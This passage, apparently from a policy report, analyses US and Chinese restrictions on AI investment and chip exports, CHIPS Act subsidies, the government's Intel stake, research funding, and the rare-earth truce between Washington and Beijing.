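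### Beijing's own limits

China has long restricted foreign ownership of internet companies, and many of them raise foreign money through a company in the Cayman Islands. Investors buy shares in the Cayman company, which has contracts entitling it to the Chinese business's profits but doesn't own the business. This is one reason the Treasury's new definition mentions control by contract. Since 2021, Beijing has also reviewed foreign investments in important information technology on security grounds, and it used this process against Meta.

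Beijing went further after Manus. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Chinese agencies had told several technology companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American money in new funding rounds unless the government approved it. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as building up its own restrictions alongside Washington's.

The US and Chinese governments are now restricting the same investments, each apparently because it thinks the other gains from them. Both could be partly right, because each would lose from the kind of deal it most wants to stop. The US is most concerned about American advice going to startups that stay in Beijing, and China about startups that leave and take their engineers with them.

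Beijing's limits also reduce the effect of the American ban, much as its reluctance to allow H200 imports reduces the effect of BIS licences. If Beijing bars China's best developers from taking American money anyway, banning Americans from offering it changes little while Beijing's policy lasts. The American ban then mostly affects companies that Beijing considers too unimportant to protect, where the security case for a ban is weakest.

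### Harmless companies and lost information

Long before the current proposal, business groups warned that investment limits could catch harmless companies. USCBC (2024), which represents American companies that do business in China, asked the Treasury to narrow its draft definition of an AI system, which included any software or hardware that operated "in whole or in part" with AI. The breadth of this definition mattered less while the compute thresholds and tests of use excluded most ordinary products. Without them, the definition could cover a large part of Chinese industry, because so many companies now build AI models into their products. The ban would cover the accounting company in the example, and perhaps also a similar company that had only adapted someone else's model.

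Defenders of a flat ban can reply that harmless companies don't always stay harmless. A company that makes delivery drones can start making military ones, and a team that builds a small model can build a large one later. By the time anyone learns what a company will become, an investor has already helped it. This is a good argument for drones and robots, where the hardware has direct military uses, but it's much less persuasive for accounting software.

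The flat ban would also deprive the Treasury of information, because investors would stop reporting new AI deals. Officials now learn from these notifications which Chinese companies attract American investors, how much they raise and on what terms. They would still receive reports of chip deals and could look for illegal AI investments, but with a budget of under $10 million they wouldn't find many. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to require reports of biotechnology investments first, so that it could learn about the risks before banning any. The same approach would suit investments in most small AI companies.

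A narrower ban could cover Chinese companies that train general-purpose models, make AI-controlled robots or drones, or sell to the military and police. Investors in companies that only build ordinary software with AI would again just have to report their investments. Investors would have to find out what kind of AI a company develops, which is harder than finding out whether it develops any, but much easier than counting the operations used to train its models. On the evidence so far, the ban would lose almost none of its effect on China's leading developers, and the Treasury would still receive reports on the other investments.

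## Public support for research and chip factories at home

The Commerce Department has paid out money for chip factories much faster than for chip research. By April 2026 it had paid $13.1 billion of the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act provided for factories, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit for Congress. By the summer it had spent only $507 million of the $11 billion for research, because it had cancelled most of the research awards.

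Washington also supports AI at home by sharing computing power with researchers and by helping companies with energy, permits and skilled workers.

| Support | Promised | Paid out | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory grants and loans | $39 billion | $13.1 billion by April 2026 | 49 projects, several of them years late |
| Factory tax credit | 35% of qualifying costs, with no cap | Depends on what companies claim | Probably the larger subsidy |
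| Chip research | $11 billion | $507 million | Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $81 billion over five years | About $9 billion a year | Little more than half the promised rate |
| Computing and AI for science | Over $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from industry | Small awards so far | 297 projects in the first year |
| Training for chip workers | $293 million | $11 million by April 2026 | Companies still report shortages |

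This support lengthens the American lead only if it improves American AI or protects it from a shock, such as a blockade of Taiwan.

### What the factory money has produced

Commerce pays each chipmaker in stages, as the company reaches milestones such as finishing a building or installing equipment. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in the summer of 2022, but Commerce did not announce the first final award until September 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that GAO's first audit found one of 40 projects complete. By April 2026, Intel had received $7.9 billion, or 60% of all the money paid.

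A company that builds a chip factory or a toolmaking plant can use the tax credit to subtract part of the cost from its taxes, without negotiation. Congress set the credit at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025. Companies have to start building before 31 December 2026 to qualify, so some will probably start projects this month that they would otherwise have started next year.

Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) traces how the schedules of the main projects have changed.

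| Factory | First planned opening | Latest date given | Reasons that companies or officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers who could install the equipment |
| TSMC, Arizona, second | 2026 | 2027 | Doubts about the subsidy, then faster work because of AI demand |
| Amkor, Arizona (packaging) | 2027 | 2028 | A new site and larger plans |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies |
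| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand |

Customer demand seems to affect when factories open more than subsidies do. TSMC had planned to open its second factory in 2028 but sped up its plans because of orders for AI chips. Intel has received all its grant money but still expects to open its Ohio factory four years late.

TSMC's first Arizona factory is the clearest success. In October 2025 it produced the first American-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the wafer had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Until Amkor or another company can package these chips on a large scale in the United States, a blockade of Taiwan would also hold up AI chips made in Arizona. Given that risk, it is odd that Commerce has neglected packaging research. In January 2025 it awarded $300 million for three packaging projects, of which it paid $11 million.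 It has since terminated one award and not decided what to do with the other two.

The Commerce Department has also moved some of the factory money away from chips. Between August 2025 and July 2026, it awarded $765 million in new grants, and about 70% went to companies that process minerals or make metals and magnets. Chip factories need some of these materials, but so do many other industries.

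### How much investment a subsidy adds

Additionality is the part of an investment that would not have happened without a subsidy. If a company would have built the same factory anyway, the subsidy did not add any investment.

Samsung's award shows how much depends on this. Commerce promised the company about $4.7 billion towards factories in Texas that will cost $37 billion. If all the costs qualify for the tax credit at 35%, Samsung will get up to another $13 billion, for a total of $17.7 billion. Dividing the subsidy by the additional investment gives the public cost of each extra dollar. The table uses two assumptions:

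- Samsung would have built nothing without help, so all $37 billion is additional.
- Samsung would have spent $17 billion anyway, because it announced a Texas factory of that size in November 2021, before the CHIPS Act passed. Only $20 billion is additional.

| Subsidy | All $37 billion is additional | $20 billion is additional |
|---|---|---|
| Grant alone, $4.7 billion | 13 cents per extra dollar | 24 cents |
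| Grant and full tax credit, $17.7 billion | 48 cents | 88 cents |

On the second assumption, Samsung itself would spend $19.3 billion of the $37 billion after subsidies, only $2.3 billion more than the $17 billion it announced in 2021.

The truth is probably in between, because Samsung may have been counting on a subsidy when it made that announcement. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that companies in the American chip industry started hiring in anticipation of public money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed a bill to support the industry. GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the CHIPS Act before submitting plans for its New York factory. But the worldwide chip shortage in 2021 also gave companies a good reason to hire, so the timing alone can't show how much the subsidy added.

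GAO's auditors compared award documents, payments and milestones with the law and interviewed officials. This is a good way to find late projects and missing plans, but it doesn't show what companies would have built without the money. Commerce's listed criteria for smaller projects that supply materials or equipment include how much a project needs the subsidy to be viable in the United States, but its listed criteria for large chip factories don't.

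To limit overpayment, Commerce required companies in 27 of the first 40 projects to share profits above an agreed level. A company that wants a larger grant has an incentive to understate its expected profits, and this condition made a low forecast risky. Commerce has since removed the condition from two projects and revised it for a third.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed a simpler test in June 2025, saying that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's cost is more appropriate. TSMC and Micron both got below 4% by announcing larger investments, and Micron received another $275 million. This is a poor test of value for money because a company that needs only 4% would probably have gone ahead without a grant, while a 15% subsidy may be good value if it decides whether the factory gets built. Trump prefers tariffs to subsidies, and besides the 25% chip duty, the White House has suggested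 broader tariffs with an offset for companies that manufacture in the US, according to Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*.

Even if a subsidy leads to factories that mostly would not have been built otherwise, those factories have to be useful, and here their value is mostly as insurance against losing chips from Taiwan. If the chance of that loss is 3% a year and the factories last 15 years, the chance of needing them is about 37%. The $39 billion in grants is then worth spending if the factories would save at least $106 billion when Taiwan's chips are lost. That is about a sixth of what the four largest American cloud companies are investing this year, so it seems achievable. If the tax credit adds almost three times the cost of the grants, as it could for Samsung, the factories would have to save about $400 billion. These estimates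 assume that all of the factories depend on the subsidy. If only half do, the required savings double.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in Intel. It received 433.3 million shares, at $20.47 each, in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. Of that, $5.7 billion came from the factory programme and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, which pays for a protected supply of chips for the military.

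The government's stake in Intel has been a good but volatile investment so far. It was worth about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November, according to Phillips (2026), *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. The November value is still 2.75 times what the government paid. An ordinary grant would have given taxpayers none of that gain.

As factory policy, the deal is much worse. In exchange for the shares, Commerce removed every milestone Intel had not yet reached. It now treats Intel's six projects as complete because the company has spent enough on eligible costs, and Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones. The government therefore gave up its main means of getting the factories built. It also offered Intel no money beyond what it had already promised, so the deal probably added little investment, except perhaps by giving Intel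 cash sooner.

The deal does discourage Intel from selling its factories. If Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. That would be expensive for the other shareholders, but this provision doesn't oblige Intel to open a factory in Ohio.

Documents from a shareholder lawsuit show the political pressure on Intel. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Commerce lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and urged it to consider how much the government's goodwill could be worth, for example in dealing with customers. The board's minutes describe the terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the terms two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, such as immediate payment. On 10 December, a judge is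 due to hear their motion to dismiss the case.

The government pursued more stakes in companies after the Intel deal. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, counts about 30 such deals and calls the administration's reading of the law "elastic". In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to put another $874 million into seven chip companies in return for shares, according to *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026). Senator Todd Young, a Republican who drafted the legislation on which the CHIPS Act was based, said in 2025 that the act was never meant to let the government take large stakes.

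Equity can be better than a grant when a company is short of cash but has good prospects, because the public then shares the profits. But the government also writes the export rules for the companies it partly owns. It now profits when Intel wins an order, so it has a reason to favour Intel over competitors such as Samsung and TSMC. If customers start to announce Intel orders shortly before they get an export licence or tariff exemption, that would suggest the government is rewarding them for choosing Intel. The Commerce Department could reduce this risk by taking non-voting shares, as long as it also keeps the construction milestones.

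### Research budgets and cancelled awards

Most of the CHIPS Act's $280 billion total was for general science, and much of that science money never arrived. Congress had only authorised it. An authorisation sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money itself in annual spending laws. Critics sometimes describe the act as a $280 billion programme, and Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* (2026) says that taxpayers put up that much to encourage chip production.

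NSF, which funds much of the basic research in American universities, has received far less than Congress authorised. The 2022 law authorised $81 billion for it over five years, an average of $16.2 billion a year, but it received about $9.1 billion in 2025 and $8.75 billion in 2026. The administration had asked for only $3.9 billion for 2026, and it has requested $4 billion for 2027, 54% less than the current budget, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the House has proposed a 20% cut and the Senate a modest increase. A stopgap law keeps agencies at 2026 funding levels until 11 December.

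Congress rejected the largest cuts last year and will probably do so again. But within the total, money has shifted away from traditional research. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, finds that NSF's main research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, while its six traditional research divisions lost 16% of their money. Engineering lost 17%. A newer division that turns research into products gained 46%, which accounts for about a third of what the traditional divisions lost. Congress had told NSF to keep every division within 5% of its 2024 level.

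The requested cut would mostly affect people. The number of researchers, teachers and students whom NSF supports would fall from over 305,000 in 2025 to about 94,000 in 2027, according to the Ecological Society of America (ESA 2026). Some would find other funding, but others would move abroad or change careers, and many of those would not come back if a later Congress restored the budget. An early sign would be fewer doctoral places, because universities have to promise students several years of support when they admit them. A fall in published research would appear much later.

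The chip research programme shows how quickly a government can lose this kind of capacity. Commerce promised $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national chip research centre with shared laboratories. Natcast signed up 200 members and began work on three facilities. In August 2025 Commerce cancelled the award, saying that the previous administration had set up Natcast illegally, and Natcast dismissed all its staff. GAO estimates that the change wasted at least two years of planning and led to $64 million in closing costs.

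Commerce now wants to run the centre itself. It has made three new awards worth $900 million, all in return for shares, and preliminary awards worth about $2 billion for quantum computing. One of the new awards gives $150 million to xLight, which is developing an alternative light source for EUV lithography. That could be valuable if it works, but individual companies have little reason to share their results. The cancelled centre would have opened its laboratories to competitors and universities. GAO found that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations.

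### Computing for researchers

University researchers can rarely afford enough AI chips to study large models. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024, gives them computing time, data and access to commercial cloud services. The National Science Foundation still described the pilot as a "proof of concept" in its 2026 budget request. A federal task force proposed a full version in 2023 that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That annual cost is less than a tenth of a percent of what the four big cloud companies are investing in 2026.

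The administration has put more effort into the Genesis Mission, which it launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by giving researchers AI tools, data and the use of national laboratory supercomputers. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). At $400,000 for a server with eight advanced chips, $2.5 billion spent entirely on hardware would buy only 50,000 chips.

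The Genesis Mission had 297 projects after its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Its largest problem is funding. Both houses of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate has proposed capping funds for Genesis work in three offices at about $468 million. APS News (2026) noted in April that the administration's own 2027 request also left out the American Science Cloud, which the department calls the "cornerstone" of the mission's platform.

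It's also unclear how much of the $5 billion adds to existing research funding. When the White House announced the pledge in July, its science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is taking money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department could settle this by publishing how much each office spent on its ordinary grants before and after Genesis began. If those grants fell by as much as Genesis grew, the mission has mainly changed what scientists work on.

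### Energy, permits and workers

American AI developers can pay for chips and power stations, but they often need permission more than money, and they may wait years to connect a large data centre to the grid. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and open federal land to them. The same month, he signed a law that ends tax credits early for new wind and solar farms, which are among the quickest power sources to build.

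A gigawatt of power can run about 550,000 B200s, or roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, if we leave out cooling. If the United States has 15 million H100-equivalents and its compute grows fourfold a year, one extra gigawatt lengthens its lead by about three weeks. The same number of chips would shorten China's lag by about three months, because China has only around 3 million. When one country has five times as much compute as the other, keeping one chip from the smaller does as much for the lead as adding five to the larger. Still, faster permits cost taxpayers very little, and American companies gain sales from them, whereas export controls lose them sales.

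Congress passed a law in 2024 that exempts certain CHIPS Act projects from federal environmental review, but not Micron's New York project, which involves filling in more than 200 acres of wetlands. Residents have gone to court over the project and asked for binding limits on the damage. Permit reviews serve a purpose, and a government that skips them may face the same objections later in court. But a fixed deadline for permit decisions would help almost every project and cost much less than a larger tax credit.

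Skilled workers are harder to replace. The Semiconductor Industry Association expects 67,000 chip industry jobs to be unfilled in 2030, though the industry has a reason to predict a shortage because it wants public money for training. TSMC's experience is more convincing evidence. The company delayed its first Arizona factory because it couldn't find enough people to install the equipment. Local unions objected when it wanted to bring workers from Taiwan, and the two sides didn't reach an agreement until December 2023.

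Immigration policy has since become less helpful. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers abroad, initially for a year. Nvidia can afford that for an exceptional engineer, but most universities and startups can't. The same month, immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery factory under construction in Georgia, which probably worried the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix.

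Immigration policy seems to be the worst-calibrated part of domestic policy. A Chinese researcher who moves to California contributes to American AI and may also leave a Chinese developer short of talent, which a factory subsidy can't do. Admitting these researchers carries some risk of espionage, but the government can screen people who will work on sensitive projects.

### Chinese state support

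China's government also spends heavily, mostly by buying shares in companies. The table sets its main funds beside American public and private money.

| Source | Amount | Period | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American cloud companies | $650 billion | 2026 | Private investment, mostly in data centres |
| CHIPS Act factory programme | $39 billion | 2022–26 | Grants and loans, some now in exchange for shares |
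| China's national chip fund, third round | 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) | 2024–39 | Shares |
| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | From 2025 | Shares |
| China's state venture fund for AI and other technology | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion), as a target | 20 years | Shares, partly with private money |

How these totals compare on an annual basis depends on how quickly the money is spent. If the third chip fund spends its money evenly until 2039, it will invest about $3 billion a year, less than half the average for the CHIPS Act's factory programme. If it spends everything in the first five years, it will invest almost $10 billion a year, more than the CHIPS Act programme's average.

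Unlike with a grant, the subsidy in a share purchase also depends on the return. If a state fund buys $10 billion of shares and accepts a 3% return when private investors would want 10%, the subsidy is worth $700 million a year. If the shares do as well as Intel's have, there may be no subsidy. Chinese cities and provinces also offer cheap land, loans and tax breaks that don't appear in the national funds' accounts. Some of that support produces nothing. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker with local government backing, planned to invest 128 billion yuan and collapsed without making a chip.

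The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some Chinese provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. For a $400,000 server, a discount of five cents per kilowatt-hour saves about $4,600 a year, or a little over 1% of its price. The discount matters more for Huawei's chips, which use more electricity for the same work, and its main effect is probably to make developers less reluctant to buy them. China's larger advantage is that it builds power stations and grid connections quickly, which also doesn't appear in subsidy totals.

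### Is private money enough?

Some people argue that the government should leave AI research to companies such as Google and OpenAI, which already spend far more than any public programme could. This is mostly right for developing leading models. The $5 billion for Genesis is less than 1% of what the four cloud companies are investing this year, and no realistic federal budget would change which company has the best model.

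But companies mainly fund research they can profit from. According to AIP, the House Appropriations Committee gave this reason when it proposed a 2% increase for the Department of Energy's Office of Science instead of the 14% cut the administration wanted. It said private companies were unlikely to fund research with "high non-commercial value". For example, every chipmaker benefits from better ways to detect defects below a chip's surface, but a company that paid for the research alone would also be helping its competitors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has spent about $347 million of the CHIPS Act's research money on 65 measurement projects, which have led to 25 new or proposed standards. Companies also rely on universities to train the people they hire.

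EUV lithography shows the value of public research and its main weakness, which is how long it takes to produce results. Scientists at American national laboratories did much of the early work in the 1980s and 1990s, partly with money from Intel and other companies. The research contributed to the technology that China finds hardest to replace, but it took about thirty years, and chipmakers first used the machines for mass production around 2019.

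Because of that delay, the choice between factories and research depends partly on how long the competition with China will last. If it is decided in the next three years, neither will help much, and Washington should concentrate on power, permits and visas. If it lasts for decades, basic research and training deserve more funding than they get now. In either case, large factories need extra grants less, because they already get a generous tax credit and TSMC has more demand than it expected. The next billion dollars would probably do more good if spent on packaging and shared research than on another factory grant.

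## What the restrictions cost

The federal budget shows what taxpayers pay for subsidies, but nobody publishes the total cost of the restrictions. American companies lose sales, which could mean less research. Chinese retaliation and the burden on other countries are even harder to measure. While AI chips are scarce, chipmakers lose less than their complaints suggest. The greater danger is that Beijing will cut off materials that American industry can't quickly replace.

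### Lost sales and market value

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the cost to companies, predates most of the AI boom. This Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. Around the announcement, the suppliers' shares did about 2.5% worse than general market movements would have predicted, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in all. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank lending later fell relative to other companies. Many dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't target, and the study found no sign that suppliers replaced lost Chinese customers with ones at home or in friendly countries.

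A share price reflects the profits investors expect in all future years, so the $130 billion loss in market value can't be added to annual figures for lost sales. It may also partly reflect investors' fear of Chinese retaliation. The loss is consistent with the 2024 CSIS analysis that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms, because a company can earn less and still protect its research budget.

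Company accounts are more exact but cover less. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s, and AMD took a charge of about $800 million in 2025 for its MI308, a similar chip. AMD then got licences, and in February 2026 it reported $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the previous quarter and reversed about $360 million of the charge. Write-offs can therefore overstate the final loss when policy changes this often.

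Jensen Huang's estimate that the Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year sets an upper limit on lost chip sales. At Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8%, that would mean $37 billion in gross profit, assuming that Nvidia won the whole market and Beijing let it. Washington now licenses the H200, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion. That is far more than Nvidia has reported selling to China, so either the number is too high or Nvidia hasn't yet counted most of them as sales. In any case, Beijing is now responsible for much of what Nvidia loses on the H200, while US rules are still responsible for lost sales of the B200 and newer chips.

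### Would the lost sales have paid for research?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, argues that lost exports reduce American research. In the most severe scenario in its *Decoupling Risks* (2025), American chip companies lose all their Chinese customers and about $77 billion of sales in the first year, and they cut research spending by $14 billion, or 24%.

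Those figures imply that companies cut research by 18 cents for every dollar of lost sales, close to the share of revenue the American chip industry normally spends on research. That is a reasonable assumption for a company with little spare cash. The scenario goes far beyond current policy, which still allows sales of most older chips and tools.

Nvidia lost almost all its Chinese AI chip sales in 2025, which makes it a good test of whether lost sales reduce research spending. Yet it spent $4.7 billion on research and development in the quarter to October 2025, 39% more than a year earlier. It also returned $37 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of that financial year, so it was not short of money for research. Its revenue has since doubled, with very little of it from China.

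Nvidia might have grown even faster with more sales to China. But while chips are scarce, other buyers will take most of the chips it can't sell there. That isn't true of chips designed only for China, as the H20 write-off shows. Once supply catches up with demand, Nvidia would lose sales, and Huawei would have had several years to win over its Chinese customers. The claim that export controls reduce American research is therefore wrong about Nvidia today, but it could become true if the chip industry slumps.

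### Why toolmakers have more to lose

China matters much more to the companies that sell chipmaking machines. It accounted for 37% of Applied Materials' revenue in the year to October 2024 and 30% a year later. Lam Research and KLA also got about a third of their revenue from China in their 2025 financial years.

Applied's Chinese sales fell by about $1.6 billion between those two years, but its sales elsewhere grew by about $2.7 billion and its research spending rose from $3.2 billion to $3.6 billion. Controls were only partly responsible for the fall in China, because Chinese factories had bought unusually large numbers of machines in 2024. Applied also returned over $6 billion to shareholders in the second year, so even a toolmaker has some room to protect its research spending.

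But a lost tool sale is more likely to be permanent. A factory tunes its production process to particular machines, then buys parts and servicing for them for years. Once it has made a Chinese etching machine work, it has little reason to go back to Lam. Japanese competitors can also sell some of the machines that US toolmakers can't, whereas no foreign company makes a close substitute for Nvidia's chips in large numbers. This strengthens the case for loosening controls on ordinary etching and deposition tools.

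### What China can withhold

Gallium and germanium are metals used in chips, optical equipment and telecommunications. China produces almost all of the world's raw gallium and more than half of its refined germanium. It began requiring export licences for both in August 2023, as Japan and the Netherlands were tightening their controls on chipmaking tools. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

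The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by a modest $3.4 billion. If a month of US lead in AI is worth $8 billion, as in the H20 example, a chip control that extended that lead by two weeks would offset the loss from a year of the ban.

China also has trouble enforcing its export restrictions. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported about as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in the five months after China's ban as in the previous three years combined. Much of it probably came from China.

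Rare earths give Beijing more power. These 17 metals are mostly cheap and used in small amounts, but some are essential for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and industrial machines. China refines over 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium. A month later Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week because it lacked magnets. A shortage of a small part can stop a whole production line, so the value of rare-earth imports is a poor measure of the damage from losing them.

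Not all of this is due to AI policy, since Beijing imposed the April 2025 controls in response to Trump's tariffs. But now that Beijing has found a tool that works, it can also use it to retaliate against US chip controls.

### The affiliates rule and the concessions of 2025

The clearest American concession was on the rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed companies, with their stakes added together. If one listed company owned 30% of a chip factory and another owned 25%, the rule covered the factory even though neither company controlled it.

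The direct cost to toolmakers was small. In October 2025 Applied Materials and Lam Research each expected to lose about $600 million in sales over the following year. At gross margins of roughly 50%, their combined loss is about $600 million in gross profit. If each month of American lead is worth $8 billion, the rule would justify that loss by extending the lead by just over two days.

The retaliation did much more harm. On 9 October, ten days after the rule took effect, Beijing announced controls on five more rare earths and extended its controls to products made abroad, as the American foreign direct product rule does. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, or $10,000 in a $10 million machine. Beijing also planned to review exports for the most advanced chip factories case by case.

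Trump threatened new tariffs of 100%, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended the affiliates rule, which had been in force for about six weeks. China gave up only a threat it had just made in exchange for the suspension of a rule that the United States wanted. The United States also halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods.

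The evidence for earlier concessions is more mixed. In early July 2025 Washington lifted its restrictions on sales of chip design software, after China had agreed in June to speed up rare-earth licences. But Washington had imposed those restrictions only weeks earlier, partly to get rare-earth shipments moving. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 reversal later that month to the same deal, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the reversal, so rare earths may not have been the deciding factor.

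The affiliates rule may also have hurt an ally. It would have covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because the company's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the US Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions on 30 September 2025. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government said it had acted because of how the company was run, so the American rule was at most part of the reason.

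### Where the truce stands

Both governments have extended the truce, but only until January. China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also extended its suspension of export controls on one group of American companies and institutions (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026) and its suspension of the gallium ban, which ends slightly later (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). China never suspended its ban on dual-use exports to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

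| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| China's October 2025 controls on five rare earths and foreign products containing them | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's export ban on 16 American companies and institutions | Suspended until 10 January |
| America's affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January |
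| China's licences for seven other rare earths | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the American military | In force |

China still has a strong hold on supply despite the truce. A licensing office can slow shipments without announcing it, and US officials complained in September that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The remaining ban on supplying military users matters more to the Pentagon than to AI companies.

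The November chip rule tested how far the US can tighten controls without ending the truce. BIS announced the rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the summit left the chip disputes unresolved. Beijing still extended the suspension of its gallium ban on 24 November.

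This suggests that Washington has more room to tighten than it seemed to have in 2025. Beijing also gains from the truce, through lower tariffs and the suspension of the affiliates rule. But a two-month extension lets Beijing wait to see how BIS handles licences, and whether Congress passes the defence bill, before it responds. It has retaliated during the truce before, though much more mildly than by cutting off rare earths. In August 2026 it tightened export controls on drones and their parts, began a security review of imported printers and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

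Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If Washington trades away the November rule there for another extension, the rule will have hindered Chinese developers only briefly, and Beijing will have learned that threats still work. The best long-term answer is to depend less on Chinese minerals. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee costs taxpayers money whenever the market price is below that minimum, but the deal reduces the pressure on Washington to bargain away any of its export controls. New mines and refineries take years to build, so the deal won't help much in January.

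### Singapore, Malaysia and other third countries

South-East Asian governments have mostly complied with the new licence requirement while asking for better terms. Singapore said it was studying the rule and exploring how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). It also said it would act against companies that break its laws. But its home affairs ministry says American investigators did little to help with Singapore's inquiries into the server maker Supermicro, despite repeated requests.

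Malaysia has more money at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit, or about $30 billion (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). On 24 November Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, and Malaysia told its data-centre operators not to host or serve them. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to follow the American rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

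It is unclear how much of that investment will disappear. Mustaffa quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project who thinks up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". The former manager also says operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to secure a good price, partly for Chinese clients, so some of that capacity might never have been built even without the US restrictions. A Johor property consultant said investors had become more selective but hadn't left. Data centres that serve American companies or ordinary websites should be affected much less than those built for Chinese AI developers.

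The rule is also affecting chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan. They have halted some shipments to Chinese buyers, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026), which doesn't name the companies or give amounts. The cost will be small if they have only paused while their lawyers review the new checks on chip designers.

Customers in these countries show little sign of moving to Chinese AI chips. Huawei can't make enough for China, so it has few to offer Malaysia. American pressure also deters buyers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law. The following week a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of them, and the government withdrew the statement a day later. Singapore's request for trusted access also suggests that it doesn't plan to switch.

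The risk that other countries buy Chinese chips will grow if Huawei gets enough memory to export them in large numbers around 2030. A government that has had to ask the US for permission for each data centre might then buy some as insurance, even if they are worse. BIS could reduce that risk with little downside by approving ordinary projects quickly.

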